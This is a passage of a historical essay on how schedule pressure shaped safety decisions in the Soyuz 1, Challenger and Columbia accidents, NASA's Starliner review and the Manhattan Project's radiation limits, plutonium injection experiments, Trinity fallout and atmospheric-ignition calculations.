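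In Live Science's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* (2011), historians said the new claims came from a single unverified source, a former KGB officer. Komarov's reported screams are close to impossible because, as Smithsonian magazine explains, the antenna he would have needed to transmit them was in the lines of the main parachute, which never came out.

The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, which draws on diaries, memoirs and transcripts of Soyuz 1's radio traffic, describes three earlier uncrewed tests, all of which failed. The first spacecraft was destroyed during its return in November 1966. The second test ended in an explosion that wrecked the launch pad. The third spacecraft came down in February 1967 with a hole in its heat shield, and recovery teams pulled it from the bottom of a lake. Most of the designers still recommended flying with a crew next.

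On 14 April, nine days before the launch, technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in Soyuz 1 and the second spacecraft due to dock with it, according to The Space Review. General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary the next day that he lacked confidence in the flight but did not have strong enough grounds to object. In March he had told Polish radio that haste had killed the Apollo 1 crew and that the Soviet programme was in no such hurry.

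Once Komarov reached orbit, a solar panel failed to open and sensors for pointing the spacecraft stopped working. Controllers cancelled the second launch and ordered him to return. His main parachute jammed in its container, the reserve parachute tangled with a smaller one that was still attached, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 km/h.

The investigators concluded that the difference in air pressure between the cabin and the thin air outside had squeezed the container and trapped the parachute. According to an unofficial version, factory staff baked the capsule's heat-resistant coating without the parachute containers in place, and when the containers were treated later, their inner walls were left rough and sticky. The Space Review points out that, on either explanation, the three cosmonauts due to fly in the second spacecraft would probably have died too.

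At least three senior people objected to the launch and were outvoted, but none of them had anticipated the parachute fault. The lack of a further test flight therefore mattered more than the ignored warnings. The earlier flights could not have revealed the fault, because two of the spacecraft never got as far as landing and the hole in the third equalised the pressure that would have squeezed the parachute container. A fourth uncrewed flight with a sound heat shield might well have exposed it. Tests can reveal hazards that nobody has imagined, so people who skip one to save time cannot know what risk they are taking.

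There is good evidence of political pressure, but its exact effect is uncertain. No cosmonaut had flown for two years, while NASA had flown ten crewed missions. May Day and a summit of Soviet-bloc leaders were approaching. Dmitry Ustinov, the Communist Party official in charge of the space programme, pressed the chief designer, Vasily Mishin, to fly. Mishin said in 1990 that someone above was always hurrying his staff, but he denied that deadlines had caused mistakes. Smithsonian magazine reports that, according to Mishin's notes, Komarov also wanted to move to crewed flights as soon as possible. The commission that investigated the crash worked under Ustinov and included Mishin, so it was unlikely to ask who had insisted on the date.

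### Challenger: how a fault became acceptable

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each joint had a pair of rubber O-rings to seal it. Engineers had expected the pressure of ignition to squeeze the joint closed, but a 1977 test showed that the joint opened instead, so the rubber had to spring outwards within a fraction of a second to fill the gap. Cold rubber is stiffer and springs back more slowly.

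The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, published a detailed history of this fault. In 1977 Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". In January 1978 he drafted a memo warning of catastrophic failure. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, did not change the design.

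On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. Nobody had expected any erosion. Managers later calculated that erosion in these joints could not exceed 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with a 0.095-inch cut still sealed, so they accepted the risk on a margin of about 5%. They also continued to rely on the second ring as a backup, although NASA had formally reclassified the joint in December 1982 as having no backup.

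In April 1985 a ring in a nearby joint at the booster's nozzle never sealed and lost 0.171 inches to erosion. The maximum possible under the latest model was 0.070 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. That July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to a vice-president of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a shuttle. Thiokol set up a task force, and in October one of its managers began a progress report with the word "HELP!" Five days before Challenger's launch, staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed in the tracking system, which Mulloy later called an error.

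### The teleconference

On 27 January forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below that temperature, and the company presented their advice to NASA by telephone that evening.

Testimony to the Presidential Commission shows how the advice changed. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the original advice, and Mulloy complained that NASA would not be able to launch until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers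 voted to launch without polling the engineers.

Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that night he and his colleagues felt they had to prove it was not ready, and they could not. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern, and one of the worst earlier leaks had occurred on a launch at 75°F.

Better analysis of the data the managers already had would have helped. They compared the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, because they left out the flights without damage. When the Commission included every flight, it counted damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. The Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results, which makes the pattern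 look somewhat stronger than it was, but the pattern was still a good reason to wait for a warmer day.

Hardy also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol therefore had stop authority in practice, but its managers gave it up. The Presidential Commission concluded that they did so "to accommodate a major customer". The officials who ran the launch never heard about the argument, and the launch director testified that he would have postponed the flight if he had. The Commission noted with surprise that nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference.

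### Schedule pressure or routine?

NASA had promised more shuttle flights than it could deliver. According to the Presidential Commission, one early plan called for a launch every week, and in 1985 the agency still projected 24 a year by 1990, although the nine flights in 1985 had strained the system. The Commission said the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main launcher had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often, as quoted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*.

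The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion about how that pressure worked. For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the archived documents and interviewed participants. She expected to find that managers had broken rules to keep to the schedule, but found that they had largely followed them. The waivers that looked like misconduct to outsiders were an official procedure, and engineers had signed many of the documents that declared the O-rings an acceptable risk. Managers and engineers treated each flight that returned with damaged rings as part of the evidence that the next could fly safely. Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept a known fault because it has not yet caused a disaster.

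She also described "structural secrecy", in which information gets lost between the layers of an organisation without anyone hiding it. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page briefing that discussed cold weather had become a single chart with no mention of temperature by the time it reached headquarters.

Vaughan's account explains the years before the accident better than the Commission's, because it covers what managers wrote before they had a disaster to excuse. It explains the evening before the launch less well. Lund and Boisjoly both testified that NASA, which usually demanded proof that a launch was safe, had that evening demanded proof that it was unsafe, so managers were departing from their routine. The schedule seems to have mattered in both periods, first by making a redesign unattractive and then by making a short delay look unreasonable.

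The Challenger records are stronger evidence than the Apollo 1 records that managers put the schedule ahead of a known hazard, but they do not prove it. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall managers told NASA headquarters that the seals were critical and that work on them needed to speed up, but that it was safe to keep flying. They did not write that the flight schedule was the reason to keep flying, and Mulloy's complaint about April comes from later testimony.

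### Columbia and the space station deadline

Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing another crew of seven. During its launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and struck the left wing. NASA's original specifications did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the tank had shed foam on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. Managers had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights.

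NASA had also promised to launch Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that day. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit a booster on another shuttle flight, and managers let the next shuttles fly before anyone had finished studying the problem. After foam struck Columbia, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Managers also discussed whether the foam would delay the following mission.

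The Board concluded that the Node 2 date had influenced many decisions and may have subtly affected how managers handled both foam strikes. The evidence supports no stronger finding. The Board was more definite about the consequences of not looking for damage. If NASA had looked, it might have been able to send another shuttle to rescue the crew, although the attempt would have been very risky.

The Board's description of NASA's culture closely matched Vaughan's account of Challenger, but it does not independently confirm that account. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the chapter in which the Board compared the two accidents. She warned afterwards that the economic strain and schedule pressure behind both were still present. The physical evidence does not depend on her interpretation. Investigators fired a piece of foam at a section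 of shuttle wing, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

### Experiments on near misses

Experiments can test whether people judge the same decision differently when luck changes the outcome, which an inquiry into a single accident cannot do. In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants rated a space project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. Both the students and the NASA employees and contractors rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both well above the manager whose mission failed.

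A second set of studies tested how near misses affect later decisions. The screens published by Dillon and Tinsley show that two groups received the same failure data, but only one also read a paragraph about past near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Its members felt safer, and this feeling seems to have guided their choice, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure.

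Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in a later paper that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and less when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Schneier (2015) quotes the paper in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

People can reasonably learn something from survival, but usually much less than they assume. The shuttle had returned safely seven times with damaged O-rings, but like Apollo's eleven safe flights, that record alone could rule out very little. It was compatible with about a one-in-three chance of disaster on each of those seven flights.

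The experiments isolate the effect of luck, which no inquiry can do. They leave out the colleagues, contracts and careers of a real programme, so they cannot show how large the effect was at NASA. They do show that the effect can occur without a deadline, so normalisation of deviance could happen in an unhurried programme too. However, people working to a deadline have more reason to welcome reassuring results and less time to question them.

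### The missing successes

Inquiries follow failures, so these four cannot show how often the same pressure ended harmlessly. It clearly did so many times. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger. The Space Review points out that Sergei Korolev, Mishin's predecessor, had also gambled on Voskhod 2, the mission that included the first spacewalk, without a fully successful test flight. The mission succeeded, and no commission examined the decision.

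The four accidents show several ways in which hurry can undermine safety: staff skip a test, managers reverse the burden of proof, or a programme keeps flying while engineers study a known fault. Serious investigations of near misses would help show how often this happens, because they would cover some of the cases in which a programme took a risk and avoided an accident.

### Starliner and Artemis

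NASA released the report of such an investigation in February 2026. Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station on 5 June 2024 for a test flight of 8 to 14 days, but its thrusters malfunctioned and it temporarily lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. After long arguments, NASA sent the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home the following March in a SpaceX capsule. Investigators finished their report in November 2025, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*.

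Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, announced that the agency now classed the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, the category given to the losses of Challenger and Columbia (Astronomy, *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, 2026). He said that more than 30 launch attempts had produced "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Michigan Public, 2026), and that the most troubling failure was in leadership and decision-making. Engineers had still not found the root cause of the thruster problem.

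Besides the date, the pressure came from NASA's goal of having two companies able to carry its crews, so that it would not depend on SpaceX alone. Investigators concluded that this goal influenced engineering and operational decisions before and during the flight, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Boeing Starliner*. Isaacman also said that NASA should have declared a serious mishap earlier and acknowledged internal pressure to keep Boeing on track. He had taken over only in December 2025, which made it easier for him to criticise other people's decisions. But the delay in declaring a mishap is what one would expect from Dillon and Tinsley's results, since everyone survived the flight.

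NASA also resisted the pressure in this case. Flying the astronauts home in Starliner would have spared the agency and Boeing public embarrassment, but managers chose not to take the risk.

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, had been warning about similar problems. The journalist Leonard David quotes its report for 2024, which cautioned NASA and SpaceX to be alert "both to complacency and schedule pressure" as SpaceX flew more often. In December 2025 the panel recommended that NASA reconsider its landing plan for Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon, according to ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*. Two years earlier it had objected that the first landing mission would attempt too many things for the first time. The panel also wanted NASA to change how it handled incidents like the Starliner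 flight.

The panel's report for 2025 set out principles for technical authority, which lets engineers enforce standards without answering to a project's managers. The first principle was assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. The Columbia board had recommended an independent engineering authority in 2003. Such an authority also needs enough experienced people, and SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts were reducing NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960.

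## How the Manhattan Project decided what was safe enough

The Manhattan Project hired radiation specialists in 1942, months before it had a working reactor, but never gave them the independence from cost and schedule that NASA's safety panel later wanted for the engineers who enforce standards. The specialists had to set limits for plutonium, which nobody had yet handled in quantity, while reporting to the people racing to build the bomb.

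### Doctors in the chain of command

Much of the early work took place at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, under the physicist Arthur Compton. Its Health Division began in July 1942 under Robert Stone, a radiologist who had treated cancer patients with radiation from the cyclotron at Berkeley. The division's physicists called their work *health physics*, which became the name of the profession of radiation protection. One of them, Herbert Parker, later ran radiation protection at Hanford, in Washington State, for DuPont, which built and operated the plutonium reactors there. Louis Hempelmann led the health group at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, from March 1943. That November, General Leslie Groves, the project's head, put the radiologist Stafford Warren in charge of the Army's medical section.

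Stone answered to Compton, Hempelmann to the Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, Parker to DuPont's managers, and Warren to the Army officers who were building the bomb. All four could recommend precautions, and a bad test result could get a worker moved to another job. The official accounts do not mention any of them having the authority to shut down a plant or postpone a test.

Hempelmann could protect workers who had already absorbed too much plutonium, but he could not stop the work that was exposing them. In June 1945 the recovery group at Los Alamos, which reclaimed plutonium from spills and finished experiments, was recording high exposures. Hempelmann wrote to Joseph Kennedy, who ran the chemistry division, that the situation "seems to be getting completely out of hand". He told Oppenheimer that he would advise Kennedy to take men off the work once there was evidence that they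 had reached the exposure limit. The first test of a plutonium bomb was three weeks away. In July the laboratory removed five workers from contact with plutonium, according to Moss and Eckhardt's *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*, an account from Los Alamos itself. The others continued in the same building until the war ended. Managers then halted plutonium research until a better building was ready, which took only until November.

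Warren's view of his job made a confrontation less likely. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Safety* (2014), he said that medicine was subservient to "winning the present war" and that "normal industrial practices were good enough". He thought special standards should apply only when there was proof of prompt, clear-cut biological changes or threats to health. Radiation can cause cancer decades later, so this rule would have allowed many harmful exposures to continue until it was too late to prevent the damage.

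The project had a good record on ordinary accidents. It counted 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries between January 1943 and June 1945, a rate it put at 62% below private industry's. But those figures cover falls, burns and similar injuries, and exclude any cancers that workers developed later.

### One-tenth of a roentgen a day

For radiation from outside the body, the project used a limit inherited from hospitals, called the *tolerance dose*. This was the exposure that experts in the 1930s and 1940s assumed would do no lasting harm. They measured it in roentgens, a unit based on the electric charge that X-rays produce in air. For X-rays, one roentgen is about equal to one rem, the unit that later standards used.

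The limit came from a rough calculation that Arthur Mutscheller presented to American radiologists in 1924. He estimated that X-ray staff in shielded rooms received roughly 60 roentgens a month, about a tenth of the dose that reddens skin, and saw no sign of injury in them. He divided by ten for safety, which gave about 6 roentgens a month, or 70 a year. An American committee later set a similar limit of 0.1 roentgen a day. *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* confirms that this limit applied to Manhattan Project workers. It dates the committee's decision to 1936, though other accounts give 1934. Over 300 working days, the limit allowed 30 roentgens, six times the annual maximum in American guidelines of 1993.

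To the project's credit, nobody had chosen the limit to suit the bomb's timetable, but the evidence behind it was poor. Mutscheller had looked for visible injuries in a small number of people over a short time, so he could not have detected a cancer that takes 20 years to appear.

### Deriving a limit for plutonium

Plutonium is mainly dangerous inside the body. It emits alpha particles, which cannot get through skin but damage cells a few hundredths of a millimetre away. The project had no experience of people who had absorbed it, so Stone began with radium, another metal that emits alpha particles and settles in bone.

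The evidence on radium came largely from young women who painted luminous watch dials in the 1910s and 1920s. They had shaped their brushes with their lips, swallowed radium, and developed anaemia, rotting jaws and bone cancer. In 1941 an American committee reviewed 27 people with known amounts of radium in their bodies. All 20 with 1.2 micrograms or more showed some injury, and none of the seven with less than 0.5 did. The physicist Robley Evans proposed that the committee members choose a level they would feel comfortable with if their own wives or daughters were exposed, and they chose 0.1 microgram.

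By January 1944 the chemist Glenn Seaborg, whose staff would soon handle much larger amounts of plutonium, was pressing Stone for research into what it did in the body. Stone had to compare the energy that each metal would deposit:

- One microgram of radium has an activity of 1 microcurie (a unit of radioactive decay), and one of plutonium 0.06, so radium decays about 17 times as fast.
- Radium's decay products emit further alpha particles in the body, so each radium decay deposits roughly three times as much energy.
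- Radium should therefore be about 17 × 3, or 50, times as damaging, weight for weight.
- Fifty times the radium limit is 50 × 0.1 = 5 micrograms of plutonium.

Project leaders adopted this limit at a meeting on 19 January 1944. Compton, who attended, thought the factor of 50 was probably the worst case. He also agreed to give scarce plutonium to Joseph Hamilton at Berkeley for experiments on rats. Hamilton received 11 milligrams in February, about 2% of all the plutonium the pilot reactor in Tennessee had produced by then.

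The animal experiments showed that the comparison was too optimistic. At doses that killed animals within 30 days, plutonium and radium were about equally toxic. At lower doses plutonium was less toxic, but typically only by a factor of about 4. Plutonium was more harmful than the comparison implied partly because it stayed on the bone surfaces next to the marrow, which makes blood cells, while radium spread throughout the hard part of the bone.

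A conference in Chicago in May 1945 failed to agree on a new limit. The Los Alamos biochemist Wright Langham then proposed a "conservative arbitrary limit" of 1 microgram, which the Army's medical office adopted in late June. Hanford, which had remote-handling equipment, set its limit at 0.5 micrograms. Langham's limit was indeed arbitrary, since Stone's method with a factor of 4 would have given 0.4 micrograms, while Langham thought 1 was probably much too low.

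Three weeks before the bomb test, the project made its plutonium limit five times stricter, knowing that it would lose skilled workers as a result. This is the best evidence that the project did not always put the deadline ahead of safety. Its reasons for the change were mixed. Langham mentioned the "medico-legal aspect" of a low limit but said that avoiding poisoning someone was even more important.

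The next revision, after the war, moved the limit in the opposite direction. In September 1949 Austin Brues told a conference of American, British and Canadian experts at Chalk River, Ontario, that plutonium was 15 times as damaging as radium in rats and mice at equal activity. Dividing the radium limit of 0.1 microcurie by 15 gives 0.0067 microcuries, or about 0.1 microgram of plutonium, which the conference recommended as the limit.

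| Date | Limit (micrograms) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 1944 | 5 | Energy comparison with radium |
| June 1945 | 1 | Animal experiments, with a rounded and cautious figure |
| September 1949 | 0.1 (recommended only) | Damage in rats and mice |
| Early 1950 | 0.5 | The 1949 figure, corrected for differences between rodents and people |

The stricter limit would have seriously delayed plutonium work at Los Alamos. The same month, President Harry Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test, and pressure to build a hydrogen bomb was growing. Brues then pointed out that rodents retained three times as much of the injected plutonium as of the radium, and that people retained at least twice as much of radium's radioactive gas as rodents did. Together these corrections raised the figure to 0.6, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan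 Project, settled on 0.5.

Brues's reasons were about the hazard, not the schedule, and they may have been right. International experts soon recommended 0.6 as well. But the laboratory had a strong motive to look for errors that made the limit too strict, and much less motive to look for errors that made it too lenient.

### Nose swabs and urine tests

To enforce a limit on plutonium in the body, someone has to be able to measure how much is there. The earliest check was a nose swab. A technician rotated a piece of damp filter paper in the worker's nostril, dried it, and put it in an alpha counter. A reading of 100 counts a minute or more indicated that the worker had inhaled plutonium dust. In May 1944 Ted Magel, who helped make the first plutonium metal at Los Alamos, had a reading of 11,372. He had lifted the lid of a crucible before putting on his respirator. The safety committee told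 him to follow the rules, and he kept working with plutonium until he left that August. *On the Front Lines* (1995), a roundtable of plutonium workers, adds that his colleague Nick Dallas also had high counts, and includes a photograph of the building's open hoods in 1944.

The swabs could not show how much plutonium had reached the blood, and a contaminated hand could give a false alarm. A urine test was better in principle, but the quantities were tiny. After an initial surge, animals excreted about 0.01% of their plutonium in urine each day. If people did the same, a worker with 1 microgram in the body would pass 0.1 nanograms a day. That much plutonium undergoes about 14 decays a minute, of which a counter would detect about 7.

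The Met Lab's method used only a tenth of a day's urine, so it would have produced less than one count a minute. Chemists at Los Alamos developed a way to process the whole day's urine. Even then, a speck of dust from a worker's hand could ruin the result. Samples averaged 20 counts a minute when workers collected them at home and 2.2 when they were collected under clean conditions. The laboratory therefore kept workers away from plutonium for two days before a test, admitted them to hospital, and gave them white cotton gloves to wear whenever they urinated.

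By February 1945 the test worked. Among 36 workers, the 14 who had once had a high nose count averaged 1.2 counts a minute, and the other 22 averaged 0.2. But the assumed excretion rate of 0.01% came from animals, and rates varied as much as fivefold between species. If people excreted plutonium at half the assumed rate, every worker would have had twice as much in the body as the test indicated. In March the results suggested that some workers already had near or above 1 microgram in their bodies.

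### The plutonium injections

Hempelmann and his colleagues decided to measure the rate in people. Hempelmann had proposed human experiments in August 1944, after plutonium solution sprayed from a tube into the mouth of Don Mastick, a young chemist. Oppenheimer approved work on the tests but wanted fewer than ten people assigned to it and preferred that any human experiments be done elsewhere. In March 1945 the Los Alamos group asked the Army's doctors to arrange a human experiment. Moss and Eckhardt write that there was no time for more animal experiments because people at Los Alamos were working seven days a week to prepare for the July test.

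On 10 April doctors at the Army hospital in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, injected 4.7 micrograms of plutonium into Ebb Cade, a cement worker in his fifties who had broken several bones in a car accident. He was otherwise in generally good health. Surgeons operating on his knee four days later took bone samples for plutonium analysis, and researchers later analysed 15 of his teeth. Langham described Cade as "an elderly male" whom the injection was very unlikely to affect.

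By July 1947 doctors in Oak Ridge, Chicago, Rochester and San Francisco had injected 18 patients with plutonium. They tried to limit the risk by choosing people who seemed unlikely to live long enough to develop cancer from it. But some diagnoses were wrong, and seven of the 18 lived for more than ten years. Doctors in San Francisco believed that Albert Stevens had stomach cancer when they injected him in May 1945. He actually had an ulcer, and lived for almost 21 more years. His injection included plutonium-238, a much more radioactive form, and his total dose of about 6,400 rem was the largest of any patient. Another patient was a four-year-old boy with terminal bone cancer.

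The patients received much more than the workers' limit, which had been 1 microgram since June 1945. The injections at Rochester, which began that October, used about 5 micrograms each. Researchers chose this dose because a smaller one might have been too hard to measure in urine, but they also knew the risk. A draft report by Langham and the Rochester doctor Samuel Bassett estimated that 5 micrograms could give some tissue ten times the accepted safe dose. In Chicago, doctors gave two terminally ill patients 95 micrograms each.

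Moss and Eckhardt think that nobody will ever know for certain whether the patients agreed to this. They argue that a doctor could have explained the experiment honestly without using the secret word "plutonium", and that someone must have told the patients something, since they had to collect all their urine and faeces for weeks. The presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) investigated in the 1990s and concluded that most of the patients probably had not consented, because nobody seems to have told them that the injections could not benefit them. One committee member disagreed with this reading of the evidence.

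The committee has the stronger case. A doctor who said he had injected Cade reported that he had not obtained consent. A 1946 memo stated that planned injections in California would probably take place "without the knowledge of the patient". When AEC officials wanted to re-examine survivors in 1973, they hid the purpose from two of them and misled other patients' families. They would have had little reason to do this if the patients had known from the start. The evidence is weaker for Chicago, where one investigator later said patients had heard the substance "might help other people".

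Doctors could have asked patients to volunteer, as an earlier experiment shows. In 1944, at the height of the war, researchers at Rochester outlined a study of polonium, another radioactive metal, to a group of hospital patients and chose five of those who volunteered. Urgency therefore does not explain why other patients were given no choice.

The injections did improve the tests. Langham and his colleagues found that daily excretion in urine, as a percentage of the amount originally absorbed, followed a simple curve, where *X* is the number of days since exposure:

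*Y* = 0.20 × *X*^(−0.74)

Suppose a worker excretes 0.1 nanograms of plutonium in a day. If the exposure happened ten days ago, the formula gives an excretion rate of 0.036% and an original intake of about 0.3 micrograms. If it happened 100 days ago, the rate is 0.0066% and the intake is about 1.5 micrograms, which is over the limit. The animal figure of 0.01% was right for a worker exposed about two months earlier. Langham's group also calculated that the body gets rid of only about 13% of its plutonium in 20 years, so a worker who had reached the limit could never safely return to the job.

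ACHRE accepted that concern for workers and national security had motivated the experiments, and that nuclear workers still benefited from the data. But it judged the injections unethical because doctors had deceived the patients and used them merely as a means to other people's ends. The Manhattan Project had treated its workers' safety as sufficient reason to endanger patients who had no part in the bomb and could not refuse.

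On 24 December 1946, more than a year after the war ended and a week before the AEC took over, Colonel Kenneth Nichols told the Army's office in Berkeley to "take immediate action to stop this work". A doctor in San Francisco still injected one more patient the following July, though that experiment may have been separate cancer research. The AEC demanded written consent and a hope of benefit for future experiments, but it kept the earlier ones secret. One official warned that publication could bring "a devastating lawsuit", according to ACHRE.

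### Hazards that could have stopped the bomb

The project was much more willing to spend time and money on dangers that could have destroyed its plants. Planners first intended to put the plutonium reactors in Tennessee but worried that an accident could spread radioactive material over Knoxville. They chose Hanford, on the Columbia River, and required that no town of more than 1,000 people be within 20 miles of the hazardous area. The Army had to acquire another huge site and remove about 1,500 residents. Planners also wanted an isolated site because it made the work easier to keep secret.

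DuPont, an experienced explosives maker, designed cautiously. The Nuclear Museum describes 29 boron-tipped safety rods that hung above Hanford's B Reactor and could drop in to stop the chain reaction. If they jammed, operators could flood the core with a boron solution, which would probably have ruined the reactor permanently. The company therefore accepted that it might have to sacrifice a plant the whole programme depended on.

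A more famous DuPont precaution concerned production. Physicists had designed a reactor with about 1,500 fuel tubes, and some of them resented the delay when the company's engineers made room for 2,004. In September 1944 the reactor started up and then shut down within hours because xenon, a product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons. Operators overcame the problem by loading the extra tubes, so the engineers' caution had saved months.

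At Oak Ridge, where factories separated uranium for the other type of bomb, the danger was an accidental chain reaction, which happens when too much uranium is brought together. Water lets this happen with far less uranium because it slows the neutrons. The Army had not told workers what they were making, so they were storing uranium solutions without knowing the danger. After the physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the problem on a visit, Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman to explain it. By Feynman's account, he told the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for safety at the plant unless the plant's staff learned how the material behaved, and they agreed after a few minutes. Feynman told the story decades later and enjoyed telling it, but it is clear that the plant changed how it stored uranium and the Army relaxed one of its strictest secrecy rules.

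In each of these cases an accident would have killed people and delayed the bomb, perhaps by months, whereas plutonium in a worker's bones or a patient's liver would not have delayed it.

### Philadelphia and Trinity

In June 1944 Groves ordered a new uranium plant at Oak Ridge and gave the contractor 90 days to build it. Its future operators trained at a Navy pilot plant in Philadelphia, where a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded on 2 September and broke nearby steam pipes. The chemical reacted with the steam to form hydrofluoric acid, which killed two engineers, Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs, and badly burned others. The Army concealed what had happened, and part of the Oak Ridge plant began operating two weeks later. The work was rushed, but that does not prove that the rush caused the explosion, and secrecy made it harder for anyone outside the project to find out whether it did.

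The people who lived near the first atomic test, code-named Trinity, knew even less. In the months before the test, project scientists warned that radioactive dust could fall on populated areas. Hempelmann and Warren organised teams to measure the fallout, and soldiers waited with vehicles in case they had to evacuate nearby settlements. But nobody told the residents beforehand, so they could not choose to leave or stay indoors. The Army prepared a false story about an explosion at an ammunition store.

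Truman was about to meet Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin at Potsdam in Germany, and Groves wanted a result before the talks began. On 16 July 1945 thunderstorms threatened to bring fallout down in the rain, so Groves and Oppenheimer delayed the test by an hour and a half. Waiting several days would have meant missing the start of the talks. After the explosion, monitors measured high radiation about 20 miles away, and later found a ranch family there whom the Army's survey had missed. The teams evacuated nobody. Five days after the test, Warren advised Groves that any future test of that size needed a site with no people within about 150 miles.

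Warren's advice shows that he understood the hazard, and he could have recommended a more remote site before the test. The siting rules for Hanford were already based on the same principle of remoteness. But unlike a reactor accident, fallout on New Mexico's ranches did not threaten the programme as long as the fallout remained secret.

### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The largest risk the project considered was the end of life on Earth. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might become hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the energy from fusion heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction could spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult Compton.

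Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* notes that Teller took his concern to several physicists. One was Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who went on to head the theoretical division at Los Alamos. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," Bethe said in 1982, as Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports. He had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

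The problem comes down to an energy balance. If a cubic metre of hot air contains *n* nitrogen nuclei, the heat that fusion produces each second is roughly:

½ × *n*² × ⟨σ*v*⟩ × *Q*

Here ⟨σ*v*⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react at a given temperature, and *Q* is the energy from each reaction. Hot air also loses energy, because its electrons radiate as they pass close to nuclei. That loss also grows with *n*², so density cancels out of the comparison and the outcome depends mainly on temperature. If the loss exceeds the gain at every temperature, the reaction cannot sustain itself.

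Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin made this comparison using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". The smallest ratio of losses to gains they found was only about 1.6, which they called disquieting. But it occurred at around 100 billion degrees, perhaps a thousand times the temperature inside a fission bomb. Starting such a reaction would also take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and even then the electrons would lose further energy in collisions with light.

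The physicists had settled the question to their own satisfaction before Trinity, but James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was still briefly afraid when he saw how bright the flash was. The full written report came a year after the test and stayed classified until 1973. Bethe (1946) discussed the question in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists before the Navy's first tests at sea, when some scientists were asking whether a bomb could set off a chain reaction in water.

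No rule determined who could accept whatever risk remained. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had been prepared to stop the project if the chance of disaster exceeded about three in a million. But the physicists' calculation compared energy gains with losses and did not produce a probability. Its reliability depended on whether they had overlooked something important. They apparently had not, but in 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force.

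The project's physicists correctly concluded that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were among the best qualified people in the world to judge. Teller, who had raised the alarm, helped to show that it was unfounded. But the same small group, all working for the project, identified the danger, calculated the risk and decided that it was acceptable. Secrecy prevented independent physicists from checking the result, and the rest of the world had no say in a risk to everyone.

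### After the German rival disappeared

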